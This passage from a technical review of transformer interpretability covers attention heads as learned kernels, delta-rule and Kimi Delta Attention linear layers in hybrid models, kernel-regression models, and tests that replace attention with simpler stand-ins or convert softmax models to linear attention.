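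In a simpler prompt about "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys at "Sally", and the model then predicted generic aunt names. This is better evidence than a correlation, because changing only the kernel's input changed the answer. The intervention required editing 3% to 10% of the model's heads, possibly because other heads compensate when some stop attending. Knowing what one head does may therefore be little help in predicting what the model would do without it.

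On a multiple-choice question, the heads that found the answer used a different kind of kernel. They matched a query feature for being about to answer such a question with a key feature for "correct answer". Moving the "correct answer" feature to another option changed the model's choice. The kernel thus compares conclusions the model has already reached, and the model did most of the computation needed to answer before these heads attended to anything.

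Some heads respond to a mismatch. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, it used a set of heads in which the features "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention score. It used a different set when asked whether a banana is red, and in those heads "red" and "banana" raised the score. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

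Luger and colleagues found a clearer case in the same model. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The vectors of a country and its cities have an average cosine of 0.17 before the head's matrices act, but the average between the country's query and the cities' keys is −0.47. A textbook kernel gives more weight to more similar points, and this head has learned roughly the reverse. A head is better described as measuring a learned relation between query and key, of which similarity is only one example.

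### How much of a score researchers can explain

A list of feature pairs is only as good as the features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid autoencoders. They choose a property, such as belonging to the category named in a question, and compare keys that match the query on that property with keys that do not:

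$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^\top \mid \text{no match}\big].$$

What the two groups share cancels, and the main directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head encodes the property. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, occupied one direction of a head's 128-dimensional space. When Lee and colleagues swapped the corresponding parts of two keys, attention moved from a word in one category to a word in another. Swapping five random directions had much less effect.

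They also studied prompts that assign nine objects to labelled boxes and then ask where one object is. Some heads located the box using both the object's place in the order, which took two or three dimensions, and its identity, which took nine or ten. Changing both parts moved most of the attention to another box, but some of the attention score remained unexplained. The method can find only properties that a researcher thinks of in advance.

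*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) identifies low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the weight matrices into components and writes each attention score as a sum over pairs of components. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further until its attention is sparse, which leaves fewer links to explain.

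Most of this work has two problems. The pairs explain a token's score, but its attention weight also depends on every other token's score, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which of those other tokens matter. The labels are also uncertain. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns that interpreting features from example texts is subjective and often incomplete or inaccurate.

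One of the best-understood heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrates the second problem. It has three apparently unrelated functions: it links successive line breaks, joins the pieces of long words, and connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs for the year function matched a leading "1" with a three-digit ending, which suggested a rule covering 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

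## Models built from fast-weight and kernel layers

A fast-weight memory of fixed size only approximates a standard softmax transformer, and the idea that such a transformer performs kernel regression on its prompt is a hypothesis. Some developers instead train networks whose layers are built as fast-weight memories, or whose predictions are explicit weighted averages of known answers. Some large language models, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, now use an update rule derived from the delta rule in about three-quarters of their layers.

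### From one forgetting rate to one per channel

The plain delta rule corrects what the memory returns for the current key, but it cannot clear the rest. If a text changes topic, the old associations stay in the matrix until overlapping keys come up again. Gated DeltaNet adds a forgetting factor $\alpha_i$ between 0 and 1, which the slow weights compute from each token. The layer first shrinks the whole memory and then applies the delta rule to what remains:

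$$S_i = \alpha_i S_{i-1} + \beta_i\,(v_i - \alpha_i S_{i-1} k_i)\,k_i^\top.$$

A factor of 0.99 at every token leaves 37% of a stored value after 100 tokens and 0.004% after 1,000. A single factor near 0 erases nearly all of the memory in one step. Each head has only one factor per token, so everything in its matrix fades at the same rate.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, gave every entry of the key, or channel, its own factor. They call the result Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). If $D_i$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the update is

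$$S_i = S_{i-1} D_i + \beta_i\,(v_i - S_{i-1} D_i k_i)\,k_i^\top.$$

Each column of $S$ belongs to one channel, and $D_i$ shrinks each column by its own forgetting factor. Each head in Kimi Linear has 128 channels, so it computes 128 factors per token, where a Gated DeltaNet head computes one. If all the factors are equal, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet.

Suppose a memory stores 5 under the key $(1, 0)$ and 8 under the key $(0, 1)$, so that $S = (5, 8)$. To forget the second value, Gated DeltaNet could multiply $S$ by 0.1, but this would leave $(0.5, 0.8)$ and lose the first value too. KDA can multiply the two channels by 1 and 0.1, which leaves $(5, 0.8)$. This works only because each key uses a single channel. If the second key is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the matrix that stores both values is $(5, 6.25)$. The same factors turn it into $(5, 0.625)$, which still returns 3.5 for the second key, because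 KDA's factors apply to channels rather than to individual associations.

In both designs, the single number $\beta_i$ controls how much old content the layer erases and how much new content it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) replaces it with two sets of factors, one for erasing and one for writing. At equal state size, Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 53.1 on language modelling and common-sense tests, against 52.1 for Gated DeltaNet. But more control does not always help. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) compared four delta-rule designs in models with 350 million parameters, and KDA, rather than Gated DeltaNet-2, had the lowest validation loss.

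### Adoption in large models

Moonshot AI first used KDA in Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, and then in Kimi K3, released in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, which drew on K3's model card and configuration file, 69 of K3's 93 layers use KDA. The other 24 use full attention, meaning softmax attention over the entire text.

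Other companies have adopted the same layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from the Russian company Yandex, describes an 80-billion-parameter model with 36 KDA layers and 12 full-attention layers. It also identifies Gated DeltaNet as the layer used in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a 2026 model from the Qwen team in its list of models that use Gated DeltaNet. Its list of models that use KDA includes some from Upstage, inclusionAI and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models.

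### Why every fourth layer keeps full attention

Kimi Linear, Kimi K3 and Yandex's model are hybrids with about three KDA layers for each full-attention layer. Zhang and colleagues keep some full attention because purely linear models have fixed-size memories, and retrieving details from long texts remains their main weakness.

The ratio comes from an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained 16-layer models with the same amount of computation and varied the share of full attention. Their validation text differed considerably from the training text.

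| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

Models with one and three KDA layers per full-attention layer performed almost equally well, and the higher ratio takes less compute to run. With 15 KDA layers per full-attention layer, the model did better than full attention on the training text but worse on the validation text. The models had a context of only 4,096 tokens, so these results give little evidence about which ratio is best for retrieval from very long texts. The other developers may have had further reasons for choosing a similar ratio.

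A KDA layer is sensitive to token order without a separate position encoding, because each new token fades or partly overwrites what the layer stored from earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed position encoding from the full-attention layers and left the KDA layers to track position. Kimi K3 also omits position encoding, and Raschka knows of no earlier frontier model that omitted it in every layer.

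### Kimi Linear against full attention

To measure the effect of the new layers, Zhang and colleagues trained three models of the same size on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used full attention in every layer, one was a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, and one was a hybrid with KDA. The last four rows of the table show results on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
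|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| LongBench v2 (long texts) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames (long texts) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear beat full attention on most tests, but full attention scored higher on LongBench v2 and Frames. The abstract's claim of a sizeable margin on all tests is therefore too strong.

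KDA may not be the only reason for the higher long-text average either. When Zhang and colleagues put a standard position encoding back into Kimi Linear's full-attention layers, the average fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below that of the model with full attention throughout. The advantage on long texts therefore depended on combining KDA with full attention that has no position encoding.

The efficiency gains are easier to attribute. Only a quarter of Kimi Linear's layers store keys and values for every token, which cuts this storage by up to 75%. With a context of one million tokens, the model took 1.84 milliseconds to generate each token, compared with 11.48 for full attention. Much of this sixfold difference comes from using the freed memory to process more texts at once. With one text at a time, Kimi Linear was about 2.2 times as fast.

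### Yandex's comparison of the two update rules

Before choosing an architecture, Yandex replaced Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, the loss fell by about 0.02, and scores rose by 2 to 6 percentage points in mathematics and by 5 points on MMLU-Pro.

In a second experiment, Yandex trained a model with the Qwen3-Next architecture on 2 trillion tokens and compared it with a model that had the new architecture and the same training data. The model with the new architecture scored higher on average over all task groups (68.6 versus 67.0) but lower on mathematics (72.1 versus 72.8). The new architecture also changed how layers combine their outputs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of KDA. However, it suggests that the mathematics gain seen in the smaller models may not carry over to other settings.

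### What the memory account predicts

The fast-weight description is exact for these layers, and it leads to testable predictions. One is that a memory that can correct stored values should recall better than one that only fades, because fading cannot replace a single outdated value. Zhang and colleagues trained two-layer models to reverse random sequences, recall the values for several keys, and track the contents of 64 separate stacks. KDA had the highest accuracy at every length up to 2,048 tokens. Mamba-2, which fades its memory but does not apply the delta rule, failed all three tasks in this setting.

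The account also explains why KDA normalises every key to length 1, which keeps the updates stable. Yandex's engineers therefore excluded KDA's queries and keys when they tried adding learned scaling after the normalisation steps in their network.

Other predictions concern what a layer can compute. The delta-rule method for tracking parity, for example, requires a step size of 2. In Kimi Linear, the step size $\beta$ is at most 1 and the forgetting factors are never negative, so a layer cannot use this method.

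Siems and colleagues extend both ranges, allowing steps up to 2 and factors down to −1. Take a memory with two channels, the factors −1 and 1, a step of 2 and the key $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The update then multiplies the old memory by

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is a rotation by 90 degrees. If the value is zero, so that the layer writes nothing new, four such updates return the memory to its starting point, and one layer can count in cycles of four. Gated DeltaNet cannot rotate its memory in a single update, because its one factor scales all channels equally.

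Siems and colleagues found that the extended version generalised best to longer sequences on synthetic tracking tasks, so ordinary KDA did lack the ability that was missing according to the algebra. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, however, the extended version had about the same general language scores as ordinary KDA.

Limited capacity only partly explains recall failures. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares several designs with memories of equal size and reports a limit on recall, an "interference wall", that a training curriculum can overcome. If changing the order of training examples can remove the limit, the matrix already had room for the associations, and the model had not learned to use it. Capacity calculations give an upper bound on what a layer can store, but a trained layer may store much less.

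### What the matrix contains

Training determines what the keys and values encode, so knowing that a matrix stores associations does not tell us what those associations represent. In the middle layers, a stored value need not correspond to any particular word.

For a KDA layer, it is at least possible to calculate how much each earlier token still contributes. Expanding the update gives

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} \beta_j \big(k_j^\top M_{j+1} M_{j+2} \cdots M_t\, q_t\big)\, v_j, \qquad M_s = D_s\,(I - \beta_s k_s k_s^\top).$$

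The bracket is a single number, so the layer is still a form of linear attention. Each matrix $M_s$ describes how token $s$ changed the memory of earlier tokens. If token $j+1$ reuses token $j$'s key with a step of 1 and equal forgetting factors, token $j$'s contribution drops to zero. Some of it can remain if the factors are unequal or if updates with overlapping keys come in between. A researcher could use this formula to find when a stored value faded and which later tokens weakened it. But the formula gives only the weight on $v_j$, not the meaning of $v_j$. Softmax attention weights have the same limitation.

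KDA may offer a better starting point for interpretation than Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet's update rule treats all directions in key space alike, so it gives no reason to examine the matrix column by column. In KDA, each column has its own decay factors. A column whose factors stay close to 1 can carry information across a whole document, while one with low factors can carry it only to nearby tokens. An obvious experiment would be to compare what these columns respond to.

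Interpretability research on hybrid models has begun to look at other signals. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies extremely large activations that spike before the full-attention layers and level off between spikes. This pattern may help explain how the linear-attention and full-attention layers interact, but the paper does not decode the associations in a matrix.

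An experiment by Cerruti and colleagues illustrates that the quantity most important to a layer's memory, the error that the delta rule corrects, need not help the next layer. The models did not improve when each layer passed this error to the next as an extra signal. Passing on the value itself, through a different route, lowered the loss slightly.

Even a complete account of the matrices would leave out much of the model, such as the 24 full-attention layers and the feed-forward networks in Kimi K3.

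### Predictions as averages of training labels

Kernel methods offer a more direct route to interpretability if the stored outputs already have a meaning. This is the case for tables of data, where each row of the training set has a known label. TabICL is a transformer that reads a whole training table and predicts the labels of new rows without any further training. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* replaces its final feed-forward network with a kernel smoother. The resulting model, KernelICL, computes an embedding $h$ for every row and predicts

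$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{K(h(x), h(x_i))}{\sum_{l} K(h(x), h(x_l))}.$$

A user can list the training rows with the largest weights and check whether they are sensible comparisons. For example, a doctor could look at the past patients whose records most influenced a prediction.

Of three kernels tested on 55 datasets with two classes, the Gaussian kernel reached an average accuracy of 82.87%. A version of TabICL with the same extra training but an ordinary feed-forward output reached 82.91%, so the explicit average lowered accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points. The original TabICL scored 83.05%, or 83.33% when it averaged 32 predictions.

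The explanation is harder to read than these figures suggest, because the weights are often spread over many rows. With the Gaussian kernel, they were on average as spread out as equal weights on about 29% of the training set. In a table of 1,000 rows, that is 290, more than anyone could reasonably inspect for each prediction. A version that averages only the five nearest rows solves this problem, but its accuracy was 81.28%.

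On a diabetes dataset, the five-neighbour version classified 75.3% of 154 test cases correctly, compared with 68.8% for ordinary nearest neighbours. Its neighbours were more alike in blood glucose and body mass index, two major risk factors, and less alike in insulin level and skin thickness. In this small test, the learned similarity apparently gave more weight to medically relevant measurements.

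The weights explain only part of the prediction. KernelICL computes a new row's embedding by letting the row attend to the labelled training rows, so the embedding may already encode the likely label before the model computes the weights, as with the label-averaging heads in GPT-J. Changing one training label would also change the embeddings and could alter all the weights. So $w_i$ is row $i$'s exact share of the final average, but it does not measure how the prediction would change if a user deleted that row.

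### Kernel ridge regression in place of attention

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cubit*, apply a kernel method to the attention layers of a language model. They replace softmax attention with kernel ridge regression, which corrects for repeated information. With a layer's keys and values as the data, the output for a query $q$ is

$$o = k(q)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1}\, V,$$

where $k(q)$ holds the query's similarities to the keys, $K$ holds the similarities among the keys, and $\lambda$ takes the place of the noise variance in the formula for Gaussian processes.

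Suppose two identical keys both have the value 10, a third, unrelated key has the value 20, and the query has a similarity of 0.5 to each. A smoother averages all three values and returns 13.3. Kernel ridge regression with a very small $\lambda$ returns 15, the same answer it would return if the repeated key had occurred only once.

Cubit had a lower loss than a standard transformer at every size tested. With 1.3 billion parameters, Cubit's loss was 3.185 and the transformer's was 3.210, a difference of about 2.5% in perplexity. Cubit's average score on seven language tests was only slightly higher, at 51.8% compared with 51.5%, and the transformer scored higher on three of them. In models with 125 million parameters, the difference in loss grew with the length of the training texts, reaching 0.05 to 0.06 at 8,192 tokens.

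These gains do not clearly support the statistical theory, because Cubit is only loosely a form of kernel ridge regression. Standard kernel ridge regression uses one kernel for all the similarities, but Cubit keeps attention's separate queries and keys. It also rescales the values by learned amounts. Zheng and colleagues got the best results when the matrix $K$ had its own learned projection instead of sharing the keys, which departs further from the standard formula.

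Cubit also shows that a kernel form need not make a model easier to interpret. Unlike a smoother, kernel ridge regression can produce negative weights. If a query has similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to two keys, and the keys have a similarity of 0.8 to each other, the weights are about 1.39 and −0.61. A multiple of the second value is therefore subtracted from the output, even though its key resembles the query. The values are also still learned vectors without labels.

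### What this implies for softmax transformers

A model made mostly of fast-weight layers can match a transformer's scores without using the same mechanism, so the success of these models does not support the original reformulations of transformers as fast-weight memories. Kimi Linear was trained with its own weights, which only had to work with KDA. We can't infer from them how a separately trained softmax model solves the same problems.

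KernelICL's kernel output and the feed-forward output had nearly the same average accuracy after the same extra training. This shows that embeddings can be trained to suit a kernel, but not that the feed-forward network had been computing a weighted average of labels.

The hybrids are, if anything, evidence that softmax attention differs from fixed-size memories. Their developers kept softmax attention in a quarter of the layers, even though it uses considerably more memory, because fixed-size memories are worse at retrieving details. These models do show that most layers of a capable language model can work without softmax attention. Whether the softmax layers of a trained transformer already behave like something simpler is a separate question, and replacing them inside the trained model would test this more directly.

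## Tests that replace a transformer with a simpler stand-in

If a simpler model explains part of a trained transformer, researchers should be able to replace that part with the model without changing the transformer's behavior. The match should also hold on unfamiliar inputs, which a close match on familiar ones doesn't guarantee. For example, small transformers trained on regression closely matched least squares until the inputs or coefficients changed.

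### Brackets and computer code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran this test on two-layer transformers that complete strings of balanced brackets, such as "([]{})". The strings had 20 types of bracket, with at most ten open at once. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open, and the single head in its second layer learned to do this.

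The trained models were perfectly accurate on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets appeared in the training data, and nearly perfect on strings with new patterns. Accuracy was about 75% when more than ten brackets were open at once.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second head in three ways. The first kept only the few directions in which its queries and keys vary most. The second sorted the queries and keys into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. Both used statistics from 1,000 training strings. The third needed no data. It replaced the softmax with one-hot attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring key. This third test is directly relevant to the max-margin reformulation, whose theorems predict the same limit for a head that selects a single token.

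The simplified model kept only four of the 32 directions, yet it made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who had tested the simplified model only on familiar patterns, then relied on it for new ones, would have predicted errors that the original does not make.

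The simplified head tended to attend to a bracket that was too early by an even number of positions. A bracket and its partner always have an even number of positions between them, so the queries and keys strongly encode whether the current depth is odd or even. The mistakes suggest that the simplified head kept this signal but lost some of the finer information about depth.

One-hot attention had the opposite problem. It matched the original model on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate, so a researcher who relied on it would overestimate the model. On some of the more deeply nested strings, the original gave the right bracket the most weight but also gave too much to others, and one-hot attention removes that error.

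In the second experiment, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code, then tested them on Java, JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower in the other three languages than in Java. The gap was largest for a head that helps to repeat earlier words. When they kept 16 of its 64 directions, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

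That head appears to be an induction head, the kind that a kernel smoother describes best. A low-dimensional description of the head's kernel worked noticeably worse outside the training language, but this does not cast doubt on the smoother formula itself.

Some unfamiliar tests produced no gap. Java functions with deeper nesting produced none, perhaps because real code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. Tests that required a model to use a familiar verb in new combinations also produced none.

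### Attention patterns as predictors

Researchers can test an interpretation of a model without building a stand-in, by checking whether it predicts what the model will do on new inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Every valid training string was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. The two rules give different answers for the string ")(", which has equal counts but is not properly nested.

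All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On strings like ")(", about a quarter of them followed the counting rule every time, and about a tenth followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. The rest were mostly in between, including 18 one-layer models that apparently used only the first symbol.

Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention, at the end of a familiar string, separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings, but only 68% of the models that followed the rule had such a head.

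A model's depth and training settings also predict which rule it learns. Li and colleagues compared predictors by how often each one ranked a nesting model above a non-nesting one, where chance is 0.5. When the test models shared their settings with models used to fit the predictor, predictions from the settings scored 0.95 and predictions from the heads scored 0.85. For settings absent from the fit, these scores fell to 0.54 and 0.73, respectively.

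They then flattened the attention in every head, so that each token attended equally to everything before it. Models with one type of nesting head followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but models with the other, more common type followed it more often. In those models, the original attention pattern had correctly predicted the rule but made the models less likely to follow it.

A head that resembles a known algorithm may thus help predict what the model will do without causing it. Tests that remove heads can also mislead if they use only familiar data. Flattening all the attention reduced accuracy on familiar strings by 0.6% on average but had large effects on the new ones.

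### Converting softmax models to linear attention

Engineers have made much larger replacements to save memory on long texts. Converting a trained model to use linear layers takes far less compute than training a new one with them.

A conversion copies the original model's weights and replaces its softmax attention with linear attention or a relative such as Gated DeltaNet, reusing the query, key and value matrices where possible. Training then usually has two main stages. In the first, each new layer learns to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced. If $a_\ell$ is the old output of layer $\ell$ and $\hat a_\ell$ the new one, the loss is

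$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat a_\ell - a_\ell\|^2.$$

The second stage, distillation, trains the whole network to match the original's probabilities $p$ for the next token:

$$\sum_t \sum_y p(y \mid x_{\le t}) \,\log \frac{p(y \mid x_{\le t})}{\hat p(y \mid x_{\le t})}.$$

Conversion takes little data. In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) converted Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters using 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of the original training data. The largest conversion cost under $2,000.

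The choice of linear layer matters a great deal. In *What Matters in Linearizing Language Models?*, Haller, Golde and Akbik (2025) trained seven kinds of layer with the same procedure on three billion tokens. At 1.7 billion parameters, plain linear attention kept 71% of the original model's average score on seven short tests, DeltaNet kept 89% and Gated DeltaNet kept 94%. Training on ten billion tokens did not close the gaps. These results broadly fit the fast-weight account, in which correcting the memory uses its capacity better than adding to it. But Kimi Delta Attention, which has finer control over forgetting, kept only 82%.

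### What the short tests miss

High scores on short tests are weak evidence that linear attention can replace softmax attention. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026), Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues compared models converted to linear attention with models given a much cruder change. This change left the softmax in place but let each token attend only to the first four tokens and the 60 most recent ones, without retraining. Information could still travel further by passing through several layers. Across many models, the cruder change kept 99% of the average score on six common tests of knowledge and reasoning, about as much as the best conversions.

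The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and QRWKV6, one of the conversions by Goldstein and colleagues. The last two columns show the original model with windows of 64 and 512 tokens.

| Test | Original | QRWKV6 | Window of 64 | Window of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six short tests | 77.2 | 77.3 | 76.6 | Not tested |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.1 | 44.1 | 0.0 | 52.8 |
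| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 36.6 | 17.7 | 54.3 |
| LongBench (long texts) | 37.9 | 27.3 | 12.0 | 17.4 |
| RULER (mostly retrieval from long texts) | 99.9 | 19.3 | 5.7 | 26.7 |

On the short tests alone, the conversion looks like a perfect stand-in. On RULER it loses four-fifths of the original's score.

Some converted models barely use their linear attention. The popular conversion method LoLCATs combines linear attention with softmax attention over a small window. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) applied LoLCATs to Mistral-7B and then switched off one part at a time.

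| Active attention | Average of six short tests |
|---|---|
| Original softmax attention | 68.3% |
| Window and linear attention | 65.5% |
| Window only | 65.6% |
| Linear attention only | 34.8% |
| None | 34.4% |

Random guessing would score about 33% on these multiple-choice tests, so the linear part had learned almost nothing useful. "Share of the original's score" is also a generous measure, because even a model with no attention keeps 50% (last row).

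In a test closer to a true substitution, Benfeghoul and colleagues also kept Mistral's original weights fixed and trained only the feature map $\phi$, so that linear attention without a window would imitate the outputs of softmax attention. The model then scored 47.2%, about 38% of the way from its score with no attention to its original score. Most of the performance that conversions recover beyond that must come from retraining the rest of the network or from any softmax they keep.

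A more accurate approximation of the softmax may not be a better replacement. *Flexformer (2026)* reports that random features severely damaged the performance of RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, whereas feature maps trained to copy its attention weights almost fully restored it. The random features match the softmax kernel on average but can be far off for a particular pair of tokens.

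Low scores can also be misleading, because a converted model may keep its knowledge but become worse at giving answers in the required format. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) makes this distinction in describing the conversion of a small Qwen model to Kimi Delta Attention. A model that always chose option A would score about 25% on a four-option test even if it still knew every answer.

### Recall from long texts

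The largest losses are in exact recall, and a few heads seem to account for most of them. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) switched off each of the 512 heads in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how much worse the model became at finding a value listed under a given key. They kept the most important heads, replaced the others with a variant of Mamba-2, which has a fixed-size memory, and retrained the model.

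| Test | Original | No softmax heads | Ten softmax heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tests, share of original average | 100% | 101% | 101% |
| Retrieval-heavy tests, share of original average | 100% | 49% | 95% |
| Finding a value by its key | 99.3% | 13.2% | 99.0% |
| Extracting facts from web pages | 78.6% | 27.7% | 71.1% |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, were enough to restore most of the lost retrieval. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters gave similar results. The fast-weight description predicts this kind of failure.

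Larger conversions can also preserve retrieval if they keep some softmax layers. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) kept nine of the 36 softmax layers in Qwen3-4B and replaced the rest with Gated DeltaNet. After about a billion tokens of ordinary conversion training, they added a third stage of two billion tokens, in which the converted model generated text and the original supplied the target probabilities at every step. This was meant to teach the converted model to recover from its own mistakes, which otherwise enter its memory and affect everything it generates afterwards.

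The converted model matched the original at finding facts hidden in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. An earlier Qwen conversion with no softmax layers had scored 0.1% on the same kind of test. The new model was worse than the original at reasoning, with accuracy falling from 96.4% to 92.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and from 73.8% to 52.5% on the harder 2024 AIME competition. Its score on common-sense tests was only 87% of the original's. Raje and colleagues kept training the nine softmax layers, so those layers may have learned to do the retrieval that the replaced layers used to do.

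A successful conversion does not prove that the original heads were fast-weight memories, because retraining changes the new layers and usually the rest of the network too. A failed conversion is also ambiguous, because the new layers may be capable of some of the recall that was lost. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) finds that linear-attention models can learn substantial recall when trained on it directly, although ordinary language-model training does not reliably produce it.

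### Rules based on short phrases

An n-gram rule is an even simpler stand-in. It predicts the next token from how often each token followed the last few tokens in the training data, so after "once upon a" it predicts "time". *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compares transformers with a large set of such rules, including ones that ignore some of the preceding tokens. The transformer's top prediction matched that of the best-fitting rule in 79% of cases on simple children's stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

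These rates are high for rules with no attention and no learned vectors, but they are inflated because Nguyen chose the best rule for each context after seeing the model's prediction. If ten independent rules each agreed with a model 20% of the time, picking an agreeing rule whenever there was one would give 89% agreement. Real n-gram rules overlap heavily, so the inflation is smaller than this. Still, the figures do not describe a program that could replace the transformer, because such a program would have to choose the rule without consulting the model. Nguyen presents the rules as a description of the predictions and leaves open why a particular rule fits in a particular context.

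### Can a model explain by leaving things out?

The standard so far has been that a stand-in should behave like the original. Many philosophers of science would consider this too strict. Physicists use a model in which gas molecules never collide with each other to explain why the pressure of a gas rises when its volume shrinks, although real molecules collide constantly. Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that such a falsehood can improve an explanation, because it shows that these collisions make no difference to the relation between pressure and volume.

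Will Fleisher applies this idea to machine learning in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). Critics object that simplified models of a neural network are unfaithful to it. Fleisher replies that they can work as idealisations, which give understanding despite being inaccurate in places. Emily Sullivan agrees in *SIDEs* (2024) that inaccuracy alone does not disqualify a model, but argues that researchers need standards for telling successful idealisations from deceptive ones. She judges that leading methods for explaining individual predictions fall short.

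Li and colleagues relax the standard differently. They call their aim instrumentalist, after the physicist Pierre Duhem's view that theories are tools for prediction. On this view, their nesting heads are useful even if they don't produce the behaviour. But an instrumentalist still needs correct predictions, and explaining the behaviour takes more than correct predictions.

Strevens argues that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the behaviour in question. One can test this by changing the omitted factor and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. It also helps to know where the idealisation stops working and why. The ideal gas law, for example, fails at high pressure because the size of the molecules and the forces between them begin to matter.

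One-hot attention does fairly well by this standard. In the bracket models, the small weights on other tokens made almost no difference up to the trained depth. They did make a difference at greater depths, where Friedman and colleagues could trace part of the discrepancy between the transformer and its stand-in to those weights. The n-gram rules do worse because they don't specify when each rule applies.

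Whether linear attention is a harmless idealisation of softmax attention depends on the behaviour being tested. It cannot be one for the heads that retrieve details from long texts, since replacing those heads removes most of the model's ability to retrieve them. The softmax may be dispensable for short knowledge tests. But models also keep their scores on those tests when each token can attend directly to only 64 others, so the scores are weak evidence about what the attention heads do with the rest of a text.
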